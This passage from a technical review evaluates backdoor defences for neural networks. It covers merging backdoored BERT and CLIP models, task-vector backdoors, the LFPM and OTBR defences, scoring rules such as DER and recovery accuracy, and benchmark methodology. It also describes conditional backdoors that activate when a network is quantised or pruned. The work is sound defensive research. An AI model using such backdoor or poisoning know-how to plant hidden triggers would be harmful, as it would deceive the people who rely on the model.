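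The ASR also depends on the arrangement. For the first pair, two other arrangements from the same search left ASRs of 23.5% and 30.0%. When Li and colleagues merged a BadNet model with a clean one, their main arrangement reduced the ASR to 12.2%, but one from a search that stopped early left it at 39.4%, about the same as plain averaging. For the first pair, switching did worse than averaging when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, with an ASR of 50.9% compared with 42.8%.

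The reason for switching is clearer when models share backdoors. In the four-model merges, it reduced the average ASR from 31.9% to 20.5%, from 62.2% to 55.7% and from 46.4% to 33.3%. The backdoors still often worked, particularly in the second merge.

On images, switching often had little room to improve on averaging. In tests with two residual networks on CIFAR-10, both methods ended with ASRs between 10% and 12%. Even a clean model had an ASR of about 10% in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, as would be expected if the test set included images from the target class, although they say they excluded those images. For the smaller residual network, switching also lost nearly 2 points of accuracy with no real gain.

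### Backdoors as task vectors

People also merge models to combine different skills by adding several task vectors to one pretrained model. If one contributor's task vector contains a backdoor, the merged model may inherit it. Backdoors designed for merging can survive it.

If a backdoor is one component of a task vector, a defender could try to subtract it. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this approach to IBVS, a 2025 defence by Pawlak and colleagues. A task vector can always be written as a clean part *c* plus a backdoor part *b*, but the weights don't show how to separate them, so the defender has to estimate *b*. Suppose the clean change to two weights is (1, 1) and the backdoor's is (0, 2). Subtracting (0, 2) from their sum leaves the clean change intact, but subtracting an estimate of (0.8, 2) leaves (0.2, 1), so most of the useful change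 to the first weight is lost.

Zhu and colleagues instead train an extra model to merge in. Their method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), is for image models and has three steps:

1. It splits the merged model's internal features into a part that is useful for classification and a part that is not. It then learns a pattern to add to images that strongly changes the second part but leaves the first mostly alone. The altered images stand in for triggered ones.
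2. It fine-tunes a new copy of the pretrained model to classify ordinary and altered images correctly. The training covers mixtures of the new model and the merged one, so that the backdoor should weaken all the way between them.
3. It fuses the two:

$$\theta'=\theta_0+(1-\lambda)\tau_{\text{merged}}+\lambda\tau_{\text{new}}.$$

The second step would be expensive if the defender had to build every mixture. LFPM mixes the two models' features instead of their weights, on the assumption that the results are nearly the same. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error is at most

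$$\tfrac12\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\kappa\,\|\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{merged}}\|^2,$$

where κ limits how sharply the features curve along the line between the models. The approximation is therefore safest for models that have stayed close together, as two fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint often do.

Zhu and colleagues merged six versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned for a different image task. One contributor's model had a backdoor aimed at another contributor's task, recognising cars. They tested two attacks, one using full fine-tuning and the other using LoRA. ACC is the average over the six tasks, and ASR is for the car task. SAM is the training method behind FT-SAM.

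| Defence | Full fine-tuning: ACC | Full fine-tuning: ASR | LoRA: ACC | LoRA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 98.4 | 58.4 | 86.1 |
| IBVS | 42.9 | 64.2 | 38.8 | 8.6 |
| SAM | 40.6 | 10.0 | 53.7 | 3.2 |
| LFPM | 58.7 | 0.5 | 54.5 | 3.8 |

LFPM was far better than the other defenses against the first attack, but SAM did about as well against the second. IBVS lowered accuracy by roughly 20 points both times, which is consistent with the difficulty of isolating the backdoor component, though a rival group ran that comparison. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had prepared for LFPM, and the ASR still fell from almost 100% to 2.4%.

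Under the first attack, LFPM lost 5 points of accuracy on average, but the loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell by 16.5 points on satellite images and 9.8 on traffic signs, but by no more than 3 on each of the other four tasks. The defender trained on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, which include little that resembles a satellite image. A similar mismatch is suspected in TSC's repair of CLIP.

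### How another model compares with a pruned copy

A pruned partner is always available because the defender makes it from the suspect model. If the defender wants to use another model and average the two without further training, that model must have the same architecture and perform the same task. Such models are easy to find for common tasks. Arora and colleagues found eight BERT sentiment classifiers on Hugging Face, and merging a backdoored model with any two of them clearly weakened the attack. A company with an unusual task may find none. It could still use Fine-mixing, which needs only the public checkpoint and some labelled examples, or fuse the suspect model with a pruned copy using optimal transport (OTBR), which needs no data.

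A pruned copy is also easier to trust, because it may retain some of the old backdoor but can't introduce a new one. Other models don't have to be clean, but their backdoors have to differ, which a defender cannot easily check. Two developers who fine-tuned on the same poisoned public dataset could share a backdoor without knowing it. The pretrained weights also need to be clean. Averaging does not dilute θ₀, so if the shared checkpoint has a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, every partner will contain it. Arora and colleagues neutralised a backdoor planted before fine-tuning, but their merge included models that had started from clean weights.

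The pruned copy also shares all of the original's training, whereas fine-tuned partners share only the pretraining, and differences in fine-tuning can affect the result. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through the data with a clean one trained for three, the ASR was 67%, much higher than for other combinations. Longer training probably produces a larger task vector, which then dominates the average. Image classifiers trained from scratch are less suited to merging because they share no starting point. Most tests of OTBR used small image classifiers, while most tests of merging used language models. None of these merging studies included OTBR, so there is no direct evidence on which works better when both are possible.

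## How can accuracy and attack success be combined into one score?

Repairs that keep more clean accuracy (ACC) often leave a higher attack success rate (ASR), so ranking them requires a rule for combining the two scores. Researchers use pass thresholds, single-number ratings and trade-off curves. These rules can rank the same repairs differently, mainly because they give different weight to lost accuracy.

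### Pass thresholds

Lin and colleagues' pass rule requires an ACC loss under 10 points and an ASR below 20%. They took the ASR limit from earlier studies and added the accuracy limit to take both scores into account. Other limits would have been just as reasonable, such as the one Peng and colleagues used for TSC, which requires an ASR below 15% but allows any loss of accuracy.

The table counts successes among the same 16 cases under three rules. The first column matches the published counts, and the other two are recalculated from the published scores.

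| Method | ACC loss under 10, ASR under 20 | ACC loss under 5, ASR under 10 | ASR under 15, any ACC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTBR | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| ANP | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| NAD | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Fine-Pruning | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| RNP | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| i-BAU | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| CLP | 2 | 2 | 2 |

OTBR comes first under all three rules, but it passes every case only under the lenient one. Under the stricter rule, it fails four cases on accuracy (LF and SSBA on CIFAR-10, and Input-aware on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100) and one on ASR (WaNet on CIFAR-10). Three of these five miss the limit by less than a point. With limits of 6 points and 11%, OTBR would pass 14 cases and ANP 9.

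RNP moves the most, from fifth place to second, when the score leaves out lost accuracy. In all five Tiny ImageNet cases, it cut ASR to zero but lost 10 to 42 points of accuracy. *TARE* points out that a defence can pass a test based only on ASR by destroying the model, so such a test also needs a minimum accuracy.

A limit in points is also stricter for some datasets than for others. NAD passed three Tiny ImageNet cases after losing 9.5 to 9.9 points. In one, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 46.4%, so the network lost more than a sixth of its correct answers. On CIFAR-10, a network that dropped 10 points would lose only about a ninth of its correct answers, but it would make more than twice as many mistakes.

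### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

A pass count treats an ASR of 19% as a success and 21% as a failure. The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) avoids this by using the size of each change. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proposed it in 2023 along with the FT-SAM defence:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR})-\max(0,\Delta\text{ACC})+1}{2}.$$

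Here ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops caused by the defence, written as fractions. A defence that cuts ASR from 1 to 0 without losing any accuracy scores 1. One that cuts accuracy from 1 to 0 and leaves ASR alone scores 0. Doing nothing scores 0.5. (The formula printed in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* swaps the two drops and misplaces the 1. It would give a perfect defence −1, so it is presumably a misprint.)

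OTBR's average drops in ASR and accuracy over the 16 cases give a DER of

$$\frac{0.9366-0.0297+1}{2}\approx 0.953.$$

Lin and colleagues did not report DER for this experiment. Calculating it for each case and averaging the results gives 0.854 for RNP, 0.850 for ANP, 0.833 for NAD, 0.757 for Fine-Pruning, 0.742 for i-BAU and 0.565 for CLP. RNP's average DER is slightly higher than ANP's, although ANP passed 10 cases under the published rule and RNP only 7.

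The two rules disagree because DER weights a point of accuracy and a point of ASR equally. On average, RNP removed 10.5 points more ASR than ANP and lost 9.6 points more accuracy, which is a small net gain in DER. If a point of accuracy were worth 10% more than a point of ASR, ANP would score higher. The 0.004 difference in DER is also too small to mean much, since each case has only one run.

DER gives clean accuracy and attack success equal weight, which few users would choose deliberately. *PBP* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, treats backdoor defence as a problem with two objectives and includes a setting that controls the balance between them, but it measures success with DER, which fixes that balance at one to one.

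DER can also give respectable scores to useless networks. Against BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, RNP cut ASR from 100% to 0% and accuracy from 56.2% to 21.9%, for a DER of 0.83. An even worse network would predict the same non-target class for every image in a dataset, such as "truck" on CIFAR-10. Its ASR would be zero, and its accuracy would be 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Its average DER over the 16 cases would be 0.638, well above CLP's 0.565, even though CLP mostly returned working classifiers.

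### Gains that the rating ignores

The max terms in DER count any rise in accuracy or ASR as zero. Zhu and colleagues included them because they expected such rises to be rare. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 112 results in OTBR's main table, all under the Input-aware or WaNet attacks. *TARE* found a similar pattern on BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Accuracy rose in 13 of 15 results under WaNet, Input-aware and BPP, whose backdoored networks start with unusually low accuracy, and in none of the 25 results under five other attacks.

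Because of this rule, an average DER can differ from the DER of the averages. In their earlier work on the NWC defence TSBD, Lin and colleagues reported that average accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70% over eight attacks, while ASR fell from about 97.3% to 2.2%. Those averages would give a DER of about 0.976, but the reported average is 0.971. The gap implies that the reported DER includes an average accuracy penalty of about 0.9 points, because losses under some attacks lowered the score while gains under others did not raise it. The signed change in accuracy is therefore worth reading alongside DER.

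### Recovery accuracy

Neither DER nor a pass rule based on ACC and ASR can tell whether triggered images that escape the target label receive the right one. Recovery accuracy can, because it is the share of triggered images from non-target classes that the network assigns to their true class:

$$\text{RA}=\frac{|\{(x,y)\in D: y\neq t,\; f(T(x))=y\}|}{|\{(x,y)\in D: y\neq t\}|}.$$

Wu and colleagues call the same quantity robust accuracy. In an invented example, two repairs of one backdoored network are each tested on 900 triggered images that do not show airplanes, and the target label is "airplane".

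| Answer | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|
| "Airplane" | 45 | 45 |
| The right class | 792 | 540 |
| Another wrong class | 63 | 315 |
| ASR | 5% | 5% |
| Recovery accuracy | 88% | 60% |

If the two repairs also have the same clean accuracy, every rule described so far ranks them equally. Yet an attacker who only wants the network to fail would succeed on 40% of images after repair B and only 12% after repair A. For a traffic-sign classifier, misreading a stop sign as a priority-road sign could be just as dangerous as the mistake the attacker planned.

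Wu and colleagues include recovery in a second rating, the robust improvement rate (RIR). It has the same form as DER but replaces the drop in ASR with the rise in recovery accuracy:

$$\text{RIR}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{RA})-\max(0,\Delta\text{ACC})+1}{2},$$

where ΔRA is the rise. Suppose the original network had a recovery accuracy of 3% and an ASR of 97%, and both repairs lost 3 points of clean accuracy. DER is then 0.945 for both, while RIR is 0.91 for repair A and 0.77 for repair B. RIR still prices a point of clean accuracy and a point of recovery equally.

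Dunnett and colleagues found the same effect in practice. They scored recovery on a scale where lower is better and 0 is ideal. With 100 clean images per class, SAU had a slightly lower median ASR than FT-SAM (2.3% against 3.3%) but a much worse recovery score (37.1 against 15.5). With 10 images per class, SAU had the lowest ASR of all the methods, 2.0%, and a recovery score of 42.1. The invertible pruning masks had a higher ASR, 4.7%, but a better recovery score, 28.5.

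Recovery is harder when there are more classes. Wu and colleagues found that the share of triggered images given neither the target label nor the right one rose from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They suggest that more classes give the network more ways to be wrong. Part of the increase is probably due to low clean accuracy, since their ordinary Tiny ImageNet network was only 57.8% accurate on clean images. But this can't explain all of it, because GTSRB networks are more accurate than CIFAR-10 ones. A sensible target for recovery accuracy is therefore the network's own clean accuracy rather than 100%.

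Lin and colleagues reported only ACC and ASR for OTBR, so it is unclear how often the fused network classifies triggered images correctly. This matters particularly for fusion, which weakens suspect neurons without removing them. Their remaining response to the trigger could be too weak to produce the target label but strong enough to prevent a correct classification.

### Trade-off curves and dominance

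Most defences have a setting that trades accuracy against ASR. In OTBR, raising the balance coefficient λ lowers both. In a pruning defence, pruning a larger share of neurons generally does the same. Plotting ACC against ASR for each value of the setting gives a trade-off curve, where each point is a different repaired network.

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Checking for dominance doesn't require weighting ACC against ASR, because anyone who wants high ACC and low ASR would prefer the dominant network. Under the Blended attack, OTBR's fused network dominates its own pruned copy. Under SSBA, neither dominates, because the pruned copy has a lower ASR but less than half the accuracy.

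On average drops in clean accuracy and attack success over the 16 cases, OTBR dominates RNP, i-BAU and CLP, and ANP dominates NAD. DER scores RNP slightly above ANP, but that matters little to a defender who could use OTBR. Only OTBR, ANP and Fine-Pruning are undominated, and choosing among them requires deciding how much clean accuracy to give up for a given reduction in attack success. In seven of the 16 individual cases, however, at least one rival dominated OTBR.

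Comparing two methods at a single value of λ can be misleading, because that value may put them at different points on their curves. In the invented figures below, each cell gives ACC, then ASR. The original network had an ACC of 93% and an ASR of 100%.

| λ | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91.0, 12 | 92.0, 30 |
| 0.5 | 90.0, 6 | 91.5, 18 |
| 0.7 | 86.0, 2 | 90.5, 5 |

At λ = 0.5, both methods pass the published rule. A has the higher DER (0.955 against 0.903), but only because it removes more of the backdoor at that setting. B at λ = 0.7 dominates A at λ = 0.5, so B is the better choice for a defender who wants an ASR of about 5%.

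Wu and colleagues plot ACC against ASR for every pair of attack and defence in their benchmark. Most defences lowered ASR with little loss of accuracy, so their points lie at about the same height as those for undefended networks. The plot helps identify defences that ruin the classifier, but it doesn't show trade-off curves because each defence appears at only one setting per attack.

The choice of which single point to publish can use information that a defender would not have. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports its method at the operating point with the highest DER, which can only be found by measuring ASR with the real trigger. This score shows how well the method could do with ideal tuning. *TARE* reports that BackdoorBench sets ANP's pruning threshold using ASR on the test set. When the threshold was set without ASR, ANP's accuracy loss on networks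 without a working backdoor rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points in the BadNets experiments and from 1.8 to 6.8 points in the WaNet experiments. Lin and colleagues used the benchmark's default settings, so ANP's ten passes may partly reflect this advantage.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found inconsistent metrics and bias in how researchers chose settings. It would be fairer to choose each defence's setting without using the trigger, then publish the trade-off curve around that setting to show what other settings would have achieved.

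### What each kind of mistake costs

A defender can derive a price for accuracy from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a share *q* of the images a network receives in use carry the trigger, an ordinary mistake costs *m*, and a successful attack costs *a*. Ignoring other wrong answers on triggered images, a repair is worthwhile if

$$q\,a\,\Delta\text{ASR} > (1-q)\,m\,\Delta\text{ACC}.$$

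Dividing by *qa* gives the price of a point of accuracy in points of ASR:

$$w=\frac{(1-q)\,m}{q\,a}.$$

DER sets *w* to 1. That would be right if, for example, one image in 1,000 carried the trigger and a successful attack did 999 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

The average drops from OTBR's main experiment make OTBR the best of the seven defences for any *w* below about 28. Fine-Pruning is best between 28 and 35, and above 35 the defender would do better to leave the network unchanged. ANP is not the best choice at any *w*, even though no other method dominates it. If one image in 10,000 carries the trigger and an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistake, *w* is about 10 and OTBR is worth using. If an attack does only 100 times as much harm, *w* is about 100 and none of the seven defences is worth using.

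A defender who isn't sure that the network has a backdoor should also account for that uncertainty, because the repair lowers accuracy either way but prevents attacks only if there is a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is *p* and the accuracy loss is the same in both cases, *w* grows by a factor of 1/*p*. At *p* = 10%, a *w* of 10 becomes 100.

The accuracy loss often isn't the same, however. *TARE* gives the expected loss as

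$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}}+p\,c_{\text{backdoored}},$$

where each *c* is the accuracy that the defence costs that kind of network. On CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets backdoors, fine-tuning cost 1.0 point and SAU 1.4, and both brought ASR to 5% or below in every run. On networks trained the same way but without a working backdoor, fine-tuning cost 0.1 points and SAU 2.7. At *p* = 10%, the expected losses are therefore about 0.2 and 2.6 points. The gap between the two defences is about six times as large as the one a benchmark of backdoored networks would show.

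The hardest quantity to estimate is *q*, because the attacker decides when to use the trigger. A program that sorts holiday photographs may never receive a triggered image, while a face-recognition lock may receive one if somebody wants to break in. The attacker may also be able to make several attempts. If ten attempts succeed independently, the chance of at least one success is 89% at an ASR of 20%, 65% at 10%, and almost 10% at 1%. Attempts with similar photographs would probably succeed or fail together, which would lower these figures, but a lock that allows unlimited attempts still needs a much stricter ASR limit than 20%.

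## How are defences compared across datasets and attacks?

To compare defences, researchers plant backdoors in a set of networks, repair a copy of each network with every defence, and score the results. The attacks, datasets and architectures they choose determine which weaknesses can show up, and the clean data and tuning each defence gets can change the ranking. Many studies of image classifiers, including the main OTBR experiment, take their attacks and default settings from BackdoorBench, which standardises only some of these choices.

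### What BackdoorBench standardises

Wu and colleagues released BackdoorBench in 2022 with 8 attacks and 9 defences, and have since expanded it to 20 attacks and 32 defences. An attack script trains a backdoored network and saves it to a file with its poisoned images. The defence scripts then load that file, so every defence repairs the same network. Each script has default settings, and researchers can download backdoored networks instead of training their own. As of November 2025, the code repository listed only 16 attacks and 28 methods of defence or detection. The list includes mode connectivity repair (MCR), but neither OTBR nor TSC.

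For their own evaluation, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, at five poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%. They used PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny (a newer convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer for images). Running every combination would give 15,360 results, but they report 11,492, so about a quarter are missing. Some gaps may be unavoidable, because ANP and two other pruning defences rely on batch normalisation, which transformers usually lack. The latest version, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in August 2025, has the same number of results and more tools for analysing them.

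On PreAct-ResNet18 with 5% poisoning, most defences removed BadNets easily but did poorly against Blended on all four datasets. A new defence tested mainly on BadNets will therefore look better than it is. Most defences also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets.

The benchmark has a selection bias because Wu and colleagues left out methods with many settings or with results that varied too much between runs. The published defences that are hardest to reproduce are therefore the least likely to be checked. Some of the 32 defences filter training data or inspect individual inputs, so they do not compete directly with fusion. Other kinds of model have separate benchmarks, including *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) for language models and *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) for image-generating diffusion models.

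### What one dataset would hide

Defences need to be compared on more than one dataset because their results can vary widely between datasets. In the main OTBR comparison, i-BAU left an average ASR of 19.41% on CIFAR-10 but 85.19% on Tiny ImageNet. RNP left 19.43% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Tiny ImageNet, but it also cut average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 56.31% to 28.38%. Fine-Pruning left 58.74% on CIFAR-10 but only 6.77% on CIFAR-100.

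These averages cover different attacks, however, because Lin and colleagues ran all seven only on CIFAR-10. The last column below shows each contrast recalculated using only the attacks run on both datasets.

| Defence and score | Datasets | Published averages | Shared attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-BAU, ASR | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 19.4, 85.2 | 8.1, 85.2 |
| RNP, points of ACC lost | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 2.7, 27.9 | 1.9, 27.9 |
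| Fine-Pruning, ASR | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 58.7, 6.8 | 35.4, 6.8 |

i-BAU's failure on Tiny ImageNet looks even worse on shared attacks. For Fine-Pruning, nearly half of the gap disappears, because CIFAR-100 had no test of Blended or LF, the two attacks that Fine-Pruning handled worst on CIFAR-10. The remaining gap comes from BadNets and SSBA, which Fine-Pruning removed much more successfully on CIFAR-100.

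The choice of attacks also affects OTBR's lead. Over all seven attacks on CIFAR-10, OTBR's average ASR was 13.6 points below that of its closest rival, i-BAU. Over the four attacks that all three datasets share, the gap was only 3.9 points.

Overall averages also depend on how the datasets are weighted. Lin and colleagues gave each of the 16 cases equal weight, so CIFAR-10 accounts for 44% of the average and CIFAR-100 for 25%. Averaging within each dataset first, and then across the three, raises ANP's accuracy loss from 2.55 to 2.99 points and lowers OTBR's from 2.97 to 2.83. ANP drops from second to fourth on accuracy, and OTBR moves from fourth to third. OTBR has the largest drop in ASR under both weightings. Neither weighting is the correct one, so a ranking that depends on the weighting is weak evidence that one method is better.

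### How much clean data each defence gets

In the OTBR comparison, most competing defences used 5% of the training images and RNP used 0.5%. The same percentage can give very different amounts of data per class, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Images per class at 5% | Images per class at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 25 | 2.5 |

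RNP's heavy loss of accuracy on Tiny ImageNet may come partly from having to repair a 200-class network with about 500 images. A share of the data that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on a dataset with 20 times as many classes. Scarce data can't explain all the differences between datasets, though. i-BAU's average ASR was 39.5% on CIFAR-100 and 85.2% on Tiny ImageNet, although it had 25 images per class on both.

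Comparing OTBR without data to other defences with data fairly tests whether a defender with no images can do as well as one with thousands. The comparison is less helpful to a defender who has 2,500 images and wants to know how best to use them. That defender could also fine-tune the fused network, which raised accuracy in Singh and Jaggi's experiments. Lin and colleagues report OTBR only without fine-tuning, so its accuracy when given the same data as the other defences is unknown. Fine-tuning could also bring back some of the backdoor, as it did after NWC pruning.

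### Defaults or tuning

Using default settings keeps researchers from tuning their own method more carefully than its rivals, but the defaults suit some defences better than others. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting for each defence, using BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10. Accuracy and ASR hardly changed for i-BAU but changed a lot for ANP, CLP and another pruning method. NAD removed Blended only when it imitated its teacher network strongly, but imitating it too strongly reduced accuracy. A pruning defence that fails at its default may therefore only need a different threshold, while a failure by i-BAU more likely reflects the method itself.

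Lin and colleagues also used the same learning rate, 0.01, for all methods, although a rate that suits fine-tuning may not suit unlearning. A better approach is to give every defence the same number of trials on separate development networks, then fix its settings before the final test. Researchers who tune on the test attacks are using knowledge of the triggers that a real defender would not have. This improves the results of every defence, especially those with the most sensitive settings.

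### Choosing λ without the trigger

Lin and colleagues recommend setting the balance coefficient λ between 0.4 and 0.8, based on ASR measured with the real trigger. A defender can use this range but can't check whether it suits another network.

With some clean images, a defender can set a limit *b* on lost accuracy and choose the largest λ that stays within it:

$$\hat\lambda=\max\{\lambda:\ \text{ACC}(0)-\text{ACC}(\lambda)\le b\}.$$

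Here ACC(λ) is the fused network's accuracy on clean images not used in the repair, and ACC(0) is the original network's accuracy on the same images. If accuracy is 93% at λ = 0, 91% at 0.4, 90% at 0.5 and 86% at 0.7, allowing a drop of at most 3 points gives λ = 0.5. The rule is sensible because a larger λ generally removes more of the backdoor, but it doesn't measure how much of the attack remains at 0.5. It also needs a fair number of images. With 500, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.3 points, although testing both networks on the same images makes the estimate of their difference more precise.

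A defender without clean images from the original task can choose λ using public data, by training similar networks, planting known backdoors in them and finding a value that works for all of them. Researchers can test this approach by leaving out one of seven attacks at a time, choosing λ on the other six and measuring ASR on the one left out. If λ also works against that attack, there is some reason to trust it against an unknown one. The suspect network's training recipe may still differ from the defender's, and *TARE* found that the recipe can matter a great deal.

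### Architecture, poisoning ratio and chance

The architecture affects both the attack and the defence. Wu and colleagues found that SSBA, WaNet and BPP were generally weaker on VGG19-BN than on networks with residual connections, while BadNets was especially strong on VGG19-BN. A low ASR after repair is therefore weaker evidence that the defence works if the attack was already weak on that architecture. Among defences, OTBR's advantage over CLP on PreAct-ResNet18 mostly disappeared on ResNet18.

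Raising the poisoning ratio can make a backdoor easier to remove. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the ASR after Fine-Pruning, NAD and ordinary fine-tuning first rose with the ratio and then fell sharply. They suggest that heavier poisoning makes a network fit clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes it more. Under one attack that leaves the poisoned images' labels unchanged, the backdoored network was 99% accurate on the fine-tuning images at 5% poisoning but only 92% at 10%. The ASR after CLP mostly kept rising with the ratio. The main OTBR comparison used 10% throughout, which may have favoured the fine-tuning defences over CLP.

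Attack success also depends on which images are randomly chosen for poisoning. Wu and colleagues report large differences when they repeated an attack with a different random choice. The choice mattered more at a poisoning ratio of 1% than at 10%.

The simplest remedy is to train several backdoored networks for each case and compare the defences on each one. Suppose that on five networks, the ASR after defence A minus the ASR after defence B is −4, −1, −6, 2 and −1 points. The ASR is 2 points lower after defence A on average, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5.8 to 1.8 points, so these results don't show which defence is better. Testing more triggered images on one network would not help, because the uncertainty comes from differences between networks.

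### The two baselines

An undefended baseline is the backdoored network before repair, and it shows how much the defence changed. A never-poisoned baseline is a network trained the same way on clean data only. It shows how accurate the network could have been and how often the trigger produces the target label without a backdoor.

OTBR's result with 0.1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned shows why the undefended baseline matters. The repair lowered ASR only from 1.23% to 1.21%, so the 2.78 points of lost accuracy brought no measurable benefit. Lin and colleagues describe the defence as successful at every poisoning ratio, and this case does meet their pass rule, but the undefended network would too.

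Lin and colleagues don't report results for networks that were never poisoned, but Wu and colleagues give the accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 after ordinary training. The other two columns are averages over the attacks that Lin and colleagues ran on each dataset.

| Dataset | Never poisoned | Backdoored, no defence | After OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0 | 66.4 | 64.1 |
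| Tiny ImageNet | 57.8 | 56.3 | 53.8 |

On CIFAR-100, OTBR's accuracy is 2.3 points below that of the backdoored networks and 6.9 below that of the never-poisoned one. NAD's accuracy, at 67.9%, is 1.5 points above that of the backdoored networks, which recovers only part of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The comparison is approximate because Wu and colleagues list the dataset's images at 64 × 64 pixels and Lin and colleagues at 32 × 32.

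A never-poisoned network is most useful as a baseline for attack success rate (ASR) when there are few classes or when the trigger badly distorts the input. In the tests of merged language models, clean models gave the target label to 42% of triggered tweets, so no repair could be expected to bring ASR close to zero. Running the defence on a never-poisoned network also measures how much harm the defence does when there is no backdoor to remove.

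### A comparison from 2026

In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (CVPR 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues ran a broader set of tests than Lin and colleagues. Their defence, LMR, identifies the likely target label and trains the network to score it well below the correct class on clean images from other classes. It then prunes the features most closely tied to that label and fine-tunes the network. They tested LMR against nine conventional attacks, including five of the seven that recur in fusion experiments, on convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

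They also tested three conditional backdoors, which stay dormant until someone compresses the network. Two become active when the user rounds the weights to 8-bit numbers, and the third when the user prunes the network. In one network, pruning by half raised ASR from 0.4% to almost 100%, so testing only the uncompressed network would have missed the backdoor. Such attacks matter for fusion because OTBR prunes a copy of the suspect network, although it prunes only 5% of the neurons. The OTBR experiments did not include any conditional backdoors.

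For the pruned network, too, the measured effect of the defence on accuracy depends on the baseline. Pruning cut accuracy from 90.9% to 81.7%. Applying LMR before pruning gave 84.1%, which is higher than the undefended pruned network but lower than the network before pruning. Comparison with a never-poisoned network, also pruned by half, would show how much of the loss came from pruning alone, but the main results include only undefended networks, not never-poisoned ones, as baselines.

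LMR reduced the average ASR to 0.5% against the nine conventional attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.4% for the best of the other defences tested, and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. Those defences included Fine-Pruning, NAD, i-BAU and RNP, but not CLP or any fusion method, so the results don't show how LMR compares with OTBR.

The two studies report sharply different scores for the baseline defences they have in common. The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 after each defence is applied. Lin and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18, and Yang and colleagues used ResNet-18.

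| Attack | Network | No defence | Fine-Pruning | NAD | i-BAU | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | PreAct-ResNet18 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 50.5 | 79.7 |
| Blended | ResNet-18 | 100.0 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 17.2 | 1.2 |
| Input-aware | PreAct-ResNet18 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 27.1 | 1.8 |
| Input-aware | ResNet-18 | 93.8 | 69.6 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 11.6 |

All four defences removed most of the Blended backdoor in the later study, even though they had less clean data. Yang and colleagues planted their backdoors in networks they had already trained on clean images, which might make those backdoors easier to remove. The architecture or the strength of the trigger could also explain the difference. In either case, OTBR's clearest advantage in its own paper, against Blended on CIFAR-10, may apply only to backdoors planted in a particular way.

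In the later study, Yang and colleagues also used clean data differently, taking their defence images from 1% of the test set, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. If they also scored the networks on those images, this could raise accuracy by at most about a tenth of a percentage point for a network that was already more than 90% accurate. Using separate images for defence and scoring would rule out this effect.

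Their ImageNet tests probably used only part of the dataset, which has 1,000 classes. Every accuracy in the main ImageNet results is a multiple of 1/1,200, and every ASR a multiple of 1/1,100, as would happen with 12 classes of 100 test images each. With a test set that small, the gap between LMR's ASR of 0.68% and the best rival's 0.95% is about three images per attack.

### A protocol for testing a fusion defence

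A fair test of a method like OTBR would cost far more in training the backdoored networks than in repairing them, since the fusion takes only seconds. BackdoorBench's downloadable networks could cover part of this. A reasonable protocol would be:

1. **Attacks and networks.** Run the same attacks on every dataset: the seven recurring ones, one that leaves labels unchanged and one conditional backdoor. Use poisoning ratios of 1% and 10%, and include a transformer as well as convolutional networks.
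2. **Repeats and baselines.** Train at least five backdoored networks for each case and five never-poisoned ones with the same recipe. Report separately any case where the undefended ASR is close to that of the never-poisoned networks.
3. **Settings.** Tune every defence with the same number of trials, on attacks and datasets that the final test doesn't use. Fix all settings, including λ, before measuring ASR on the final networks.
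4. **Clean data.** Compare the defences with no images, then with 2, 25 and 250 per class where the dataset allows it. Keep these images out of the test set, and let the fusion method use them for fine-tuning too.
5. **Fusion controls.** Score the pruned copy alone and plain averaging at several values of λ alongside the full method.
6. **Scores.** Measure clean accuracy, ASR and recovery accuracy before and after repair, and apply each defence to the never-poisoned networks as well. For conditional backdoors, compress the networks before scoring them.
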